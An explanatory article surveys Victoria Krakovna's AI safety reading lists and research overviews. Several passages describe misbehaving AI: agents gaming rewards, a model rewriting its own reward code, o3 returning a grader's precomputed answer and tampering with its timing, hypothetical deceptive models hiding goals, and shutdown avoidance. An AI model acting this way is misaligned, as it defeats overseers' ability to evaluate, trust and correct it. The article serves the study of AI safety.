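# Victoria Krakovna's AI safety resources page and research overviews

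## Victoria Krakovna and her AI safety reading list

Victoria Krakovna is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Since 2016 she has published guides to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The earliest is an annotated reading list, "Introductory resources on AI safety research", which she later replaced with the AI Safety Resources page on her blog. She has also written overviews that compare or classify the field's research directions.

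Krakovna holds a doctorate in statistics and machine learning from Harvard, according to her biography in *Paradigms of AI alignment*, Tufts University's announcement of a talk she gave on alignment research. In *Current Issues in AI Safety*, a panel discussion published by the research organization FAR.AI, she recalled that she came to the subject as a graduate student by reading the online forum LessWrong. In the early years of the Future of Life Institute, which was founded in 2014, she helped organize conferences for AI safety researchers and machine learning researchers, who were, she said, "very separate communities at that time". When she spoke on the panel, around 2024, she had been at DeepMind for seven years and was working on tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models, such as skill at persuasion or cyberattacks.

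### Alignment, reward and the boat race

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers want. According to the abstract of the Tufts talk, the systems should also "not knowingly act against our interests". Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can. But the problem already appears in small reinforcement learning experiments, and many of the technical papers on Krakovna's reading list assume that setting.

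In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward it can expect over time. The designer specifies what they want mainly through the reward function, the formula that turns events into rewards. If the formula leaves out something the designer cares about, training gives the agent no incentive to preserve it.

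A boat race that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) became a standard illustration. OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a game in which most people think the goal is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

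The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared, instead of completing the course. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent more on average than human players. Circling was the better policy by the measure the researchers had chosen, because each lap yielded three more hits, while a boat that completed the course would stop scoring.

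Clark and Amodei suggested several ways to avoid such results. An agent could learn by imitating human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts as it trained. Or it could practise on many similar games and infer that racing games are usually about finishing. They warned that the last method could fail too, because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little even where the stakes are higher.

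Krakovna has done much to name and document this kind of failure. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. She had posted a collection of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, on her blog in April 2018. Two years later it held around 60, which she had taken from older lists and other researchers' contributions. According to her Tufts biography, she is often best known for this collection.

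The cases in the 2020 article show that a specification can go wrong in many ways. In one experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down instead. A better specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but such conditions are easy to overlook until an agent violates one. Human feedback did not prevent this kind of failure either. An agent learning to grasp an object from human feedback placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a flaw in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

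Designers often add intermediate rewards, known as shaping rewards, because an agent learns slowly if it gets no reward until the end of a task. Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets in CoastRunners as shaping rewards, and note that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a value Φ(s) to every state s of the game, and the agent's extra reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. With γ equal to 1, a loop that ends in the state where it began gives no extra reward because the gains and losses along the way cancel out, whereas the CoastRunners boat got points from the targets on every lap.

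Whether specification gaming is a fault depends on the purpose. A researcher testing learning algorithms may welcome an agent that finds an unexpected way to a high score, and Krakovna and her co-authors accept in their 2020 article that gaming is a good sign in that case. It is a problem when someone needs the agent to do the intended task, such as stacking blocks. A strong algorithm may also find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss, so they expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve. This is the main reason the literature on much more powerful systems includes amusing failures in games.

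### What the reading list contains

The Future of Life Institute keeps a copy of Krakovna's reading list, *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (2016). The list is meant to get readers "up to speed on the main ideas in the field". Its roughly forty entries begin with general arguments for taking the subject seriously, followed by technical overviews, papers on particular problems, and other people's collections.

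The opening part, on motivation, has separate selections for two audiences. The four items for a popular audience include a *New York Times* article and Tim Urban's long essay on the blog Wait But Why. Krakovna recommends the essay as an accessible introduction "with cute hand-drawn diagrams" and points readers to corrections by Luke Muehlhauser.

Three of the six items in the selection for technical readers come from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher: a talk, an interview, and a short reply to the claim that AI risk is a myth. The selection also includes Krakovna's own essay, "AI risk without an intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a scenario in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, with each improvement helping it make the next, and very quickly surpasses human abilities. Krakovna calls the scenario overemphasized and argues that people who doubt it still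 have reason to think about safety. The essay was a sensible choice for machine learning researchers, whose doubts about AI risk might well have begun with that scenario.

Eight technical overviews follow. Some are research agendas, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Chris Olah and others, which Krakovna describes as dealing with accident risks in both current machine learning systems and more advanced future ones. Others are older and more speculative. Steve Omohundro's "The basic AI drives", from 2007, argues that sufficiently advanced systems are likely to develop drives to preserve themselves and acquire resources, whatever objectives their designers assign them. This part also includes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The overviews use two quite different styles of argument, one based on the faults of existing systems and the other on reasoning about what any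 highly capable agent would do.

The longest part, with eighteen entries, sorts technical work by problem.

In value learning, a system works out what people want, so that nobody has to write the whole reward function by hand. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system watches a person act and infers the reward function that would explain the behaviour. Its standard form assumes that the person is demonstrating the best way to do the task. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, replaces that assumption with a game in which the human actively tries to teach the agent. Krakovna summarises this contrast in one sentence, which is enough for a reader with some background to decide whether to open the paper. In her note on another entry, about whether robots should be obedient, she writes that blind obedience can get in the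 way of learning human preferences.

The boat race appears under "Reward gaming / wireheading". Wireheading is when an agent takes unintended shortcuts to maximize its objective, in the extreme case by seizing control of its own reward signal. Krakovna's most substantial note in this group is on *Reinforcement learning with a corrupted reward channel*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues. She writes that the paper distinguishes the true reward from a corrupt one, proves that reinforcement learning agents cannot overcome the corruption, and offers a framework for giving the agent extra information so that it can. The boat race illustrates the negative result, since an agent that sees only its score cannot tell that the lagoon's points, unlike those on the course, do not reflect what the designers wanted.

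The next heading, "Interruptibility / corrigibility", covers whether people can stop or correct a system without it resisting. Krakovna writes that *Safely interruptible agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, formally defines interruptibility and finds that off-policy agents are more interruptible than on-policy ones. She does not explain the two terms. An on-policy learner estimates the value of the behaviour it carries out, interruptions included, so frequent interruptions can teach it to avoid the places where they happen. An off-policy learner estimates the value of the best available behaviour, even while it is doing something else, so an interruption need not distort what it learns.

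Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems on tasks where people cannot check every step, has only two entries. One is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others, in which people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and the agent learns a goal from their choices. The last group, headed "Other", has three works. Krakovna describes one of them, by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, as "An intractable but enlightening definition of low impact for AI systems", so readers know not to expect a usable algorithm but still have a reason to read the paper.

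Her notes are less helpful elsewhere. She describes *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, as a computable algorithm for the logical induction problem, which tells a newcomer little. The problem is how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Five of the eighteen technical entries have no note. The list includes no textbook or course on machine learning, so its technical half suits people who already know the basics. Krakovna also links to a set of guidelines and an AI Safety Syllabus for people who want to go into research.

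For further reading, the list ends with the publications of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a bibliography from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, papers by the Future of Life Institute's grantees, and Christiano's blog on AI control.

### How she chose, and what she left out

Krakovna wrote at the top of the list that she had selected the resources "for relevance and/or brevity" and did not mean the list to be comprehensive. A book as long as *Superintelligence* could therefore qualify on relevance alone. She also asked readers to tell her about any must-read works that were missing, and thanked three people for their feedback.

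Krakovna gives a further criterion in a note at the end of the technical part, where she says she left out work on "less neglected areas of the field" and lists four examples. Safe exploration concerns how an agent can try new actions without doing damage. Distributional shift is the change in conditions between training and use, which can make a reliable system fail. Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a system err. Interpretability research tries to work out what is going on inside a trained model. For references on these topics, she sends readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the Berkeley bibliography.

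Choosing neglected topics makes sense for a short list. A machine learning researcher in 2017 could hardly miss adversarial examples, but might never have come across corrigibility. However, a newcomer who takes the headings for a map of the field could conclude that AI safety consists mostly of value learning, reward problems and off-switches. Krakovna's own research was broader. In November 2017 she and seven others co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), which presents a set of simple test environments for reinforcement learning agents. It covers reward gaming and safe interruptibility, which have headings on the reading list, but also safe exploration and distributional shift, which she had left out. The omissions therefore reflect where she thought newcomers needed help more than which problems she thought worth studying. Her account of the field later included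 interpretability too, which the abstract of her Tufts talk gives as an example of research that makes other alignment work more effective.

The list is one well-placed researcher's selection rather than a survey, and it also leans towards people she worked with. Five of the eighteen technical entries have an author who also appears on the gridworlds paper (Everitt, Orseau or Leike). Such overlap was hard to avoid because the research community was small in 2017, and the list does include work from Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

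### From the reading list to the resources page

The Future of Life Institute's copy is dated 29 February 2016, but its text must be later. Nine of its entries are dated 2017, and it also includes the boat race article, published in December 2016, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June of that year. Somebody evidently revised the list and kept the original date, so the copy is poor evidence of what Krakovna recommended in February 2016. Some of the headings may also be additions, since the better-known of the two papers under scalable oversight dates from 2017.

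Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists the version on her blog, Krakovna's *Introductory resources on AI safety research* (2017), with the date 19 October 2017. That fits the Institute's copy, which includes several papers from 2017 but not *AI Safety Gridworlds*, from November. The two texts differ in places. Krakovna describes the subject as "long-term AI safety" on the blog, while the Institute's copy has only "the field". The blog version also opens with a bracketed note that directs readers to AI Safety Resources for the most recent version of the list, so the resources page continues the reading list under another name.

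The start of the new page is harder to date. *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* (2020), a guide to writing about alignment, describes a resource by Krakovna as "Regularly updated since August 2017" and still receiving updates. This is probably the resources page, because the other obvious candidate, her collection of specification gaming examples, did not appear until April 2018. If so, she maintained the page for at least two and a half years.

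The clearest description of the page's contents is a one-line entry in Linda Linsefors's directory *lots of links* (2024), which describes a list of motivational resources and key papers for some subfields of AI safety. Both features go back to the reading list, which had a part on motivation and grouped technical papers by problem. The entry does not mention research agendas, courses or organizations. The reading list included agendas among its overviews and linked to several organizations' publications, so the page may well have kept them, but this is unconfirmed, as is whether the page lists any courses.

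The name may have changed as well. In 2026 the *Self-study* list on the directory AISafety.com had an entry for "Victoria Krakovna: AI Alignment Resources", described as helping people get up to speed on the main ideas in AI alignment. The original reading list on her blog used almost the same phrasing, but with "long-term AI safety" instead of "AI alignment". If the entry reproduces Krakovna's own title and description, she had narrowed the page's stated subject from the long-term safety of AI in general to the problem of making advanced systems do what people want. AISafety.com may also have written the wording itself.

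It is unclear when the page was last revised. Another AISafety.com directory, *Media channels*, dates the last post about AI on Krakovna's blog to 2023, but she could have edited this page since then without publishing a post.

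## The 2017 and 2018 overviews: comparing research assumptions

Krakovna's reading list sorts papers by the problem they address. Her August 2017 post *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* instead compares the assumptions behind the research. She wrote that long-term AI safety is "an inherently speculative research area" because nobody knows what designs, algorithms or objectives advanced systems will have. She concluded that different teams should work under different assumptions, so that at least one team is more likely to be right, even though some of the research would turn out to be useless.

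### How research assumptions differ

Krakovna first considers how closely future general AI systems will resemble current ones. If they use similar algorithms, they will probably share some safety problems, and today's solutions should carry over to some degree. For example, she expects that a general system based on reinforcement learning would game its reward function more cleverly than current agents do. People who assume similarity often expect the remaining breakthroughs to combine and improve existing components, as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo did.

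Researchers who assume that future AI systems will be similar to current ones tend to test current systems, while others are more likely to derive safety properties from first principles or look for alternative designs that would be safe. Krakovna thought that safety researchers in industry generally assumed more similarity than those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work. She added that experiments on current systems might teach general lessons even if future systems differ, so a researcher can value them without assuming similarity.

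Researchers also choose how abstractly to tackle a problem. In value learning, the most concrete option is to write down explicit ethical constraints. Indirect normativity is at the abstract end, with designers specifying a procedure for working out what the system should value. Krakovna suggested combining the levels. Designers could directly specify obvious, stable preferences, such as breathable air, and leave vague or disputed concepts, such as fairness and harm, to more abstract methods. The overlap would provide a backup. For example, a system that failed to recognize air pollution as harm would still have a direct instruction to keep the air breathable.

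Researchers must also decide whether to define a concept explicitly or have the system learn it from data. One paper on low-impact AI explicitly defined a system's impact by breaking the world down into about 20 billion variables. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, an agent learned from people's feedback to do a backflip, which is hard to specify directly. Krakovna doubted that explicit definitions would work on their own, but thought they could give researchers some idea of the ideal objective that learning from data should approximate. This choice overlaps with the choice of abstraction level, since a written ethical constraint is both concrete and explicit.

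The last choice is how modular to make the system. At one extreme, developers train a single system end to end, and at the other, they build it from many separately trained parts, each responsible for particular tasks. With separate parts, they can limit what each one can do and use some to check others. For example, one part could propose actions while another vetoes dangerous ones. According to Krakovna, MIRI's research focused on a unified agent, while Eric Drexler had done most of the safety work on highly modular systems, and his more recent work was not yet public.

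She then looked for reasonable assumptions that few people were exploring. Her list included moderate similarity between current and future systems, modular general AI, and less popular algorithms such as evolution strategies, which improve an agent by testing many slightly altered copies. She also thought that research on side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes to its surroundings, needed more abstract work. Researchers had proposed ways to penalize side effects without formally defining them. Work on wireheading, by contrast, had plenty of theory but too few experiments.

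Krakovna defended MIRI, whose research she called "somewhat controversial", on the same grounds. No other group was exploring its combination of assumptions, so it covered possibilities that the rest of the field left out. A reader can accept this defence and still think MIRI's assumptions are probably wrong. But any eccentric project can claim a unique combination of assumptions, so the argument needs a limit. Krakovna restricted the portfolio to "reasonable" assumptions, but did not say how to judge which assumptions are reasonable or how much effort each deserves.

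Krakovna thought the Future of Life Institute's grants had helped encourage variety by drawing in researchers from different backgrounds. She also mentioned the idea of funders awarding grants by lottery among proposals that had passed a quality check.

### Should safety research be diversified?

One objection to the comparison with an investment portfolio is that investors and safety researchers have different aims. Investors diversify to reduce variance, and will often accept a lower expected return in exchange. Safety researchers want to maximize the chance of success, so lower variance has no value in itself, and perhaps everyone should work on the most promising approach.

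This does not follow, because each extra team on the same approach usually adds less than the one before. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose assumption A holds with probability 0.6, and otherwise assumption B holds. Each of four teams works under one assumption. If its assumption holds, a team succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others; if not, it fails. One success is enough to solve the problem, so with n teams on A and the rest on B, the chance of solving it is 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ) + 0.4(1 − 0.7⁴⁻ⁿ).

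| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.456 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.514 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.510 |

The fourth team on A matters only if A holds and the other three fail, so it adds 0.062 to the chance of success, whereas on B it would add 0.12. Three teams on A and one on B is therefore the best split, even for someone who cares only about the chance of success.

Putting all four teams on A is better under other conditions. With the same success rates, it is the best choice if A's probability exceeds about 0.745. It is also best if the fourth team is so much better suited to A that its chance of success on B, if B holds, would be below about 0.15. Concentration can also be better when teams need one another's results. If solving the problem took two successes instead of one, putting all four teams on A would give a 0.209 chance of solving it, compared with 0.130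 for three on A and one on B, and 0.09 for two on each.

The case for a portfolio therefore depends on how uncertain the assumptions are, how easily researchers can switch approaches, and how soon extra researchers on one approach stop adding much. Krakovna estimated none of these. Her conclusion was reasonable for a field that knew little about future AI, but it applies to the field as a whole and gives a particular team little reason to abandon the work it does best.

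### The 2018 discussion with Jan Leike

At an effective altruism conference in London in 2018, Krakovna and Jan Leike, the lead author of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, examined the assumptions behind their own kind of research. Krakovna described the session in *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* (2018).

Researchers who take the machine learning approach work on safety problems that they expect in advanced AI and can already study in current systems. Those who take the foundations approach start from the problems they expect in superintelligent AI and try to understand and solve them from first principles. Experiments provide feedback that theory alone cannot, but the resulting solutions may not work for systems very different from current ones.

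To explain this worry, Krakovna borrowed an analogy from another researcher's blog post. A city planner in the horse-and-carriage era might have worked hard to clear manure and carcasses from the streets. Cars made both problems irrelevant and brought air pollution instead. A comparable change in AI would be deep learning or reinforcement learning becoming obsolete.

But the planner could also have invented brakes, stop lights or seat belts for carriages, all of which would have been useful for cars. Leike suggested that the planner could imagine super-fast horses and come up with highways closed to pedestrians. Some fears would have been unfounded, such as harm to the human body from high speeds, but Krakovna considered this an acceptable downside of preparing early. The examples benefit from hindsight, but they suggest that a useful test of a proposed solution is to ask which features of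 current AI it depends on. Brakes stayed useful after cars replaced horses because collisions depend on speed and weight, whatever pulls the vehicle, while manure removal depended on the horse.

Krakovna and Leike similarly rated a list of assumptions from the same blog post. They scored each assumption from 1 to 10 on how much machine learning safety work relies on it and on how likely it is to hold for general AI. Krakovna presented the ratings as "a quick intuitive judgment rather than prolonged reflection".

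They agreed on most of the assumptions. Safety work relied strongly on reinforcement learning, which they defined broadly enough to include evolution strategies, and they would be "very surprised" if general AI did not operate in that framework. The work also relied strongly on discrete action spaces, in which an agent chooses from separate options, such as left or right, instead of a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel. This was the only assumption the work relied on strongly that they did not strongly expect to last. Krakovna was not sure how much that mattered, because she expected good methods for dividing continuous ranges into discrete steps.

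Researchers often train a system first and test it afterwards, or assume that the rules of its environment stay the same. Krakovna and Leike worried less about these simplifications, which they thought were useful for early versions of safety methods and would not be hard to move beyond. Much of their work concerned the design of good objectives, which did not depend on how the system learned.

An audience member raised a further assumption, that an agent is separate from its environment. Real AI systems are part of the world they act on, and MIRI was studying agents of that kind. Krakovna thought machine learning safety work relied heavily on this assumption, and that the assumption was moderately likely to hold. Another participant argued that if there are many ways to build general AI, the ones with the most money and effort behind them are the most likely to succeed, which gives a general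 reason for confidence in current methods.

The second half of the session compared two ways to give a system the right objective. In human-in-the-loop methods, people provide feedback or other guidance as the system learns. One example is reward learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) sets out a research agenda based on this method, in which an agent's reward function is learned from its user's feedback. Problem-specific methods each address one kind of failure, for example by measuring an agent's impact so that designers can penalize side effects.

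Human-in-the-loop methods can address many problems at once. Krakovna and Leike thought the best arguments for relying on them alone were that a system might learn some safety-relevant concepts without extra design work, and that feedback could help with unforeseen problems. But designers may struggle to tell when a system has had enough of the right feedback to behave safely. The best reasons to add problem-specific methods were that they could steer learning towards safe solutions and help people understand the system better, giving them more reason to trust it. Krakovna regarded the two kinds of method as complementary. This applied the portfolio argument to a single system, which could use both.

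### The same assumptions in 2025 and 2026

Krakovna was later a core contributor to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. The paper sets out five assumptions. The first is that developers will keep building the most advanced systems within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. The others are that AI capabilities will not stop rising at human level, that the timing of highly capable AI is uncertain, that AI could accelerate its own development by automating research, and that capabilities will grow without large jumps.

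The plan assumes that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it favours safety measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. It also assumes that AI may surpass the people who supervise it, so it calls for AI systems to help with the supervision. If research accelerates, AI may have to do more of the safety research too.

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm more broadly than reinforcement learning, as increasing computation and data, using them for learning and search, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. Their reasons for expecting it to last resemble the participant's argument in 2018. Companies have invested heavily in equipment and skills that suit current methods, and would risk wasting much of that investment if they switched. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that rising costs could encourage a search for cheaper alternatives,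 and that science has seen many paradigm shifts.

They also consider what would happen if they were wrong. If progress within the paradigm stalled before AI became dangerous, much of their research would lose its relevance, along with the danger it addresses. If a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. DeepMind's answer to this version of the horse-and-car problem is to bet on the current paradigm and be ready to change course.

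So far, the bet on reinforcement learning has held up. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large body of text and other data before developers train it for particular kinds of behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists reinforcement learning, along with data on human preferences. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a similar sequence for an open model. After the earlier stages of training, its developers used reinforcement learning to produce separate experts in five areas, including search and scientific reasoning, and merged them. They then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, to close the remaining gaps.

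Krakovna and Leike were right about reinforcement learning, although they defined it so broadly that the prediction was fairly safe. The assumption of discrete actions has lasted better than they expected, because a language model writes by choosing one word or word fragment at a time from a fixed vocabulary. They did not discuss pre-training on text, which has given safety researchers another place to intervene. OpenAI reports that its alignment improvements for Astra ranged from the composition of the pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning. The older problem of reward gaming remains, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a review of reward hacking in the company's reinforcement learning environments.

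In 2017, Krakovna discussed similarity, or whether future systems will work like current ones. Continuity, as Shah and colleagues define it, is the separate assumption that general capabilities will not jump far ahead of increases in computation, data and research effort. Progress could still be very fast if those inputs grew quickly. If the assumption holds, developers can test their safety measures on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next, without having to prepare for arbitrarily powerful AI. Continuity allows for occasional surprises, provided they are not too large, frequent or general. In the research literature, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance performance on a task to over 90 percent in one step of scaling.

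GPT-6 Astra came close to such a case. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model handles unfamiliar environments, it scored 99.9 percent, against 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran Astra with two changed settings, which may explain part of the gain. Astra's score also rose from 22.4 to 64.6 percent on a test of scientific work at the computer, but only from 59.9 to 60.3 percent on a life sciences test and from 60.9 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure. Because the very large jump on ARC-AGI-3 was not general, it is stronger evidence against smooth progress on individual tasks than against continuity as DeepMind defines it.

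Shah and colleagues do not want everyone to rely on the same assumption, so they also recommend investing in longer-term research, including agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents that MIRI is known for. As the four-team example shows, a developer that is confident in the current paradigm has good reason to concentrate its own work there, while other researchers prepare for the possibility that the developer is wrong.

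## The 2022 overview and the 2025 short course

In 2022 Krakovna published "Paradigms of AI alignment: components and enablers", a post based on a talk to student groups in London and Oxford. It divides the field in a new way, by what research contributes to an aligned system. Alignment components are the parts of the problem that developers have to get right, and alignment enablers are research directions that make those parts easier to get right. Krakovna refers readers to the resources page for more detail on each area, so the post also serves as a guide to how the works listed there fit together.

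### Three specifications and the gaps between them

Krakovna starts from three versions of an AI system's objective, which she takes from an earlier taxonomy of safety problems. The ideal specification is what the designer has in mind. The design specification is the objective the designer implements, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective an observer could infer from the system's behaviour.

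A system is misaligned when its revealed specification differs from the ideal one. Outer alignment means that the design specification matches the ideal one, and inner alignment means that the revealed specification matches the design specification. The boat race is a failure of outer alignment, and an experiment with another video game, CoinRun, shows a failure of inner alignment.

| | Boat race | CoinRun, with the coin moved |
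|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | Finish the course ahead of the other boats | Get the coin |
| Design specification | Points for hitting targets | Reward for getting the coin |
| Revealed specification | Hit as many targets as possible | Reach the end of the level |
| Where the mismatch lies | Between ideal and design | Between design and revealed |

In CoinRun, an agent runs through a level full of obstacles and enemies. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading for the end produced the same behavior and the same reward. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles and enemies, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned skills that worked in the new levels, but not the goal its designers intended.

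Krakovna calls this goal misgeneralization and attributes it to underspecification. The system learns about the design specification only through the training data, and several goals may fit those data equally well. If two reward functions satisfy R₁(x) = R₂(x) for every situation x that occurs in training, the training rewards do not distinguish between them, and the system learns whichever goal the learning process happens to favour, which may not be the one its designers meant. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal may do worse at the intended task than one that acts at random.

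The gap between design and revealed specifications also includes ordinary robustness failures, in which a system simply performs badly in new conditions. Krakovna expected these failures to matter less as systems improved, but a more capable agent could still have the wrong goal.

She also describes a more speculative form of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system learns to run a search process with its own objective. By analogy, evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people plan and pursue other things. In 2022, Krakovna called this hypothetical for AI but likely to arise at some point. She was most worried about a system that pursues an undesired goal and hides this from its designers because it "knows" they would object.

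### Methods for outer and inner alignment

For outer alignment, Krakovna considered scalable oversight, or supervising work that people cannot easily check, the most promising class of approaches.

One foundational proposal is iterated distillation and amplification. In the distillation step, developers train an agent to imitate a person's judgment. In the amplification step, the person uses that agent as an assistant to judge harder questions. Developers then train a new agent to imitate the assisted person, and the cycle repeats. For example, someone reviewing a very large computer program could judge reports from assistants that each checked one part. The method works only if people can break a task down in this way. The assistants might all miss a flaw that appears only when the parts run together.

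In safety via debate, two AI systems argue over a question and a human judge decides between them. Each has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's case and to make complicated arguments understandable. According to Krakovna, the key assumption is that it is easier to argue for truth than for falsehood. If a debater makes a false argument and neither its opponent nor the judge can find the error, the judge may reward the wrong side.

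The third approach, eliciting latent knowledge, comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, and aims to get a model to report its knowledge honestly. Part of the model acts as a "reporter" that answers questions and should translate the model's representation of the world into human concepts. The reporter might instead predict which answer a person would find convincing. Where people can check the facts, both kinds of reporter may give the same answers, so training may not separate them. This is the same problem as in CoinRun, although ARC treated it as the core of outer alignment.

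A solution would fully inform supervisors about the consequences of a model's actions, so they could give correct feedback. ARC's researchers thought they might find one without first defining "honesty" or "agency". Krakovna was "somewhat pessimistic" about that but hoped she was wrong, because progress on such foundational questions is hard. She still recommended the problem to people entering the field, who could try ARC's method, a game in which a builder proposes a solution and a breaker looks for a counterexample. If the builder proposed debate, for instance, the breaker might object that it needs so much computation that developers would prefer an unaligned system.

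Krakovna offered less on inner alignment. Developers can vary the training data, for example by placing the coin in many locations, so that "get the coin" and "reach the end" no longer earn the same reward. But they have to know which features to vary, and an advanced system will meet situations that differ from training in ways they didn't anticipate.

They can also try to have the system track every goal that fits its training. In a reply to a reader, Krakovna explained that such a system could notice when the candidate goals conflict in a new situation and, for example, defer to a person. A CoinRun agent like this would stop to ask when it saw a coin halfway through the level. It is unclear how a system should combine the goals when it has to act without asking, and a realistic system might have far more than two goals.

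She suggested countering deceptive models with debate, in which an opponent could point out the deception, and with tools for inspecting a model's reasoning. A reporter that honestly disclosed the model's knowledge would also help, so the same methods appear on both sides of her division.

### The enablers

The first enabler is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained model's inner workings. In one image-recognition model, researchers traced how a unit that detects cars combines signals from units that detect windows at the top of the picture and wheels at the bottom. Others found similarly meaningful components in language models. Another group changed a small set of a language model's internal values so that it treated a false claim as true, and the change carried over to other contexts. Krakovna took this as evidence that such models store knowledge locally, which would make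 it easier to study. Because similar principles had worked for two quite different kinds of model, she was more optimistic about understanding advanced systems with new designs.

The second enabler is the study of bad incentives, which Krakovna sorts by the same two gaps. Specification gaming and side effects belong to outer alignment. If a vase stands in an agent's path and the reward function does not mention it, the vase in effect has no value, and the agent will knock it over to save time. Reward tampering and power-seeking belong to inner alignment. An agent has reason to avoid being switched off whatever its goal, which she illustrates with Stuart Russell's remark that a robot "can't fetch you coffee if it's dead".

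Under foundations, she includes attempts to define agency in terms of cause and effect, work on agents that are part of the world they act on, and the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is the idea that any agent would learn certain concepts about the world. If it is true, AI systems will probably acquire concepts like those people use, and it will be easier to interpret the systems and to tell them what people want.

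### Reward tampering since 2022

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that delivers the reward. Krakovna's example is a small grid world in which the word "reward" sits next to a diamond. The agent can earn more by pushing the word next to a rock instead, because there are more rocks than diamonds. She wrote that tampering was "not yet an issue for present-day AI systems". She expected it to arise in general systems because they would have more possible actions and a fuller model of the world, including their own reward.

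Ordinary cheating leaves that process intact. For example, a coding agent might write a program that works only on the tests it has seen. It would be tampering if it instead edited the script that turns the test results into its reward.

Language models have since tampered with their rewards in experiments. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, then gave it access to its own reward code. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, describes a less contrived case. When asked to write faster code, OpenAI's o3 model found and returned the answer that the grading program had already calculated, and interfered with the grader's timing. This is closer to tampering than the boat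 circling the lagoon, but o3 was being evaluated and was not learning from the score.

People use "reward hacking" for both cheating and tampering, so Anthropic's 2026 review of reward hacking in its training environments is not in itself evidence of tampering. Krakovna's statement was reasonable in 2022 but is now out of date, because models can tamper when they have access to the reward code. The clearest case, however, comes from an experiment that researchers designed to elicit tampering.

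### Is the outer/inner division useful?

Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, criticized the division in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023). He summarized the strategy he opposed in three steps: capture what people want in a loss function, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing it. A loss function is a numerical measure of error that training reduces, and it plays much the same role as a reward function. Turner argued that every step contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

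Turner's main point is that a reward is a tool for shaping a system and need not describe the finished product. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, without caring about lifted paws for their own sake. Similarly, a sculptor's chisel does not have to look like the statue. Turner also thought that complete success at inner alignment would be dangerous. An agent that cared only about high evaluations would look for errors in the evaluation, so its designers would need an evaluation with no exploitable flaws.

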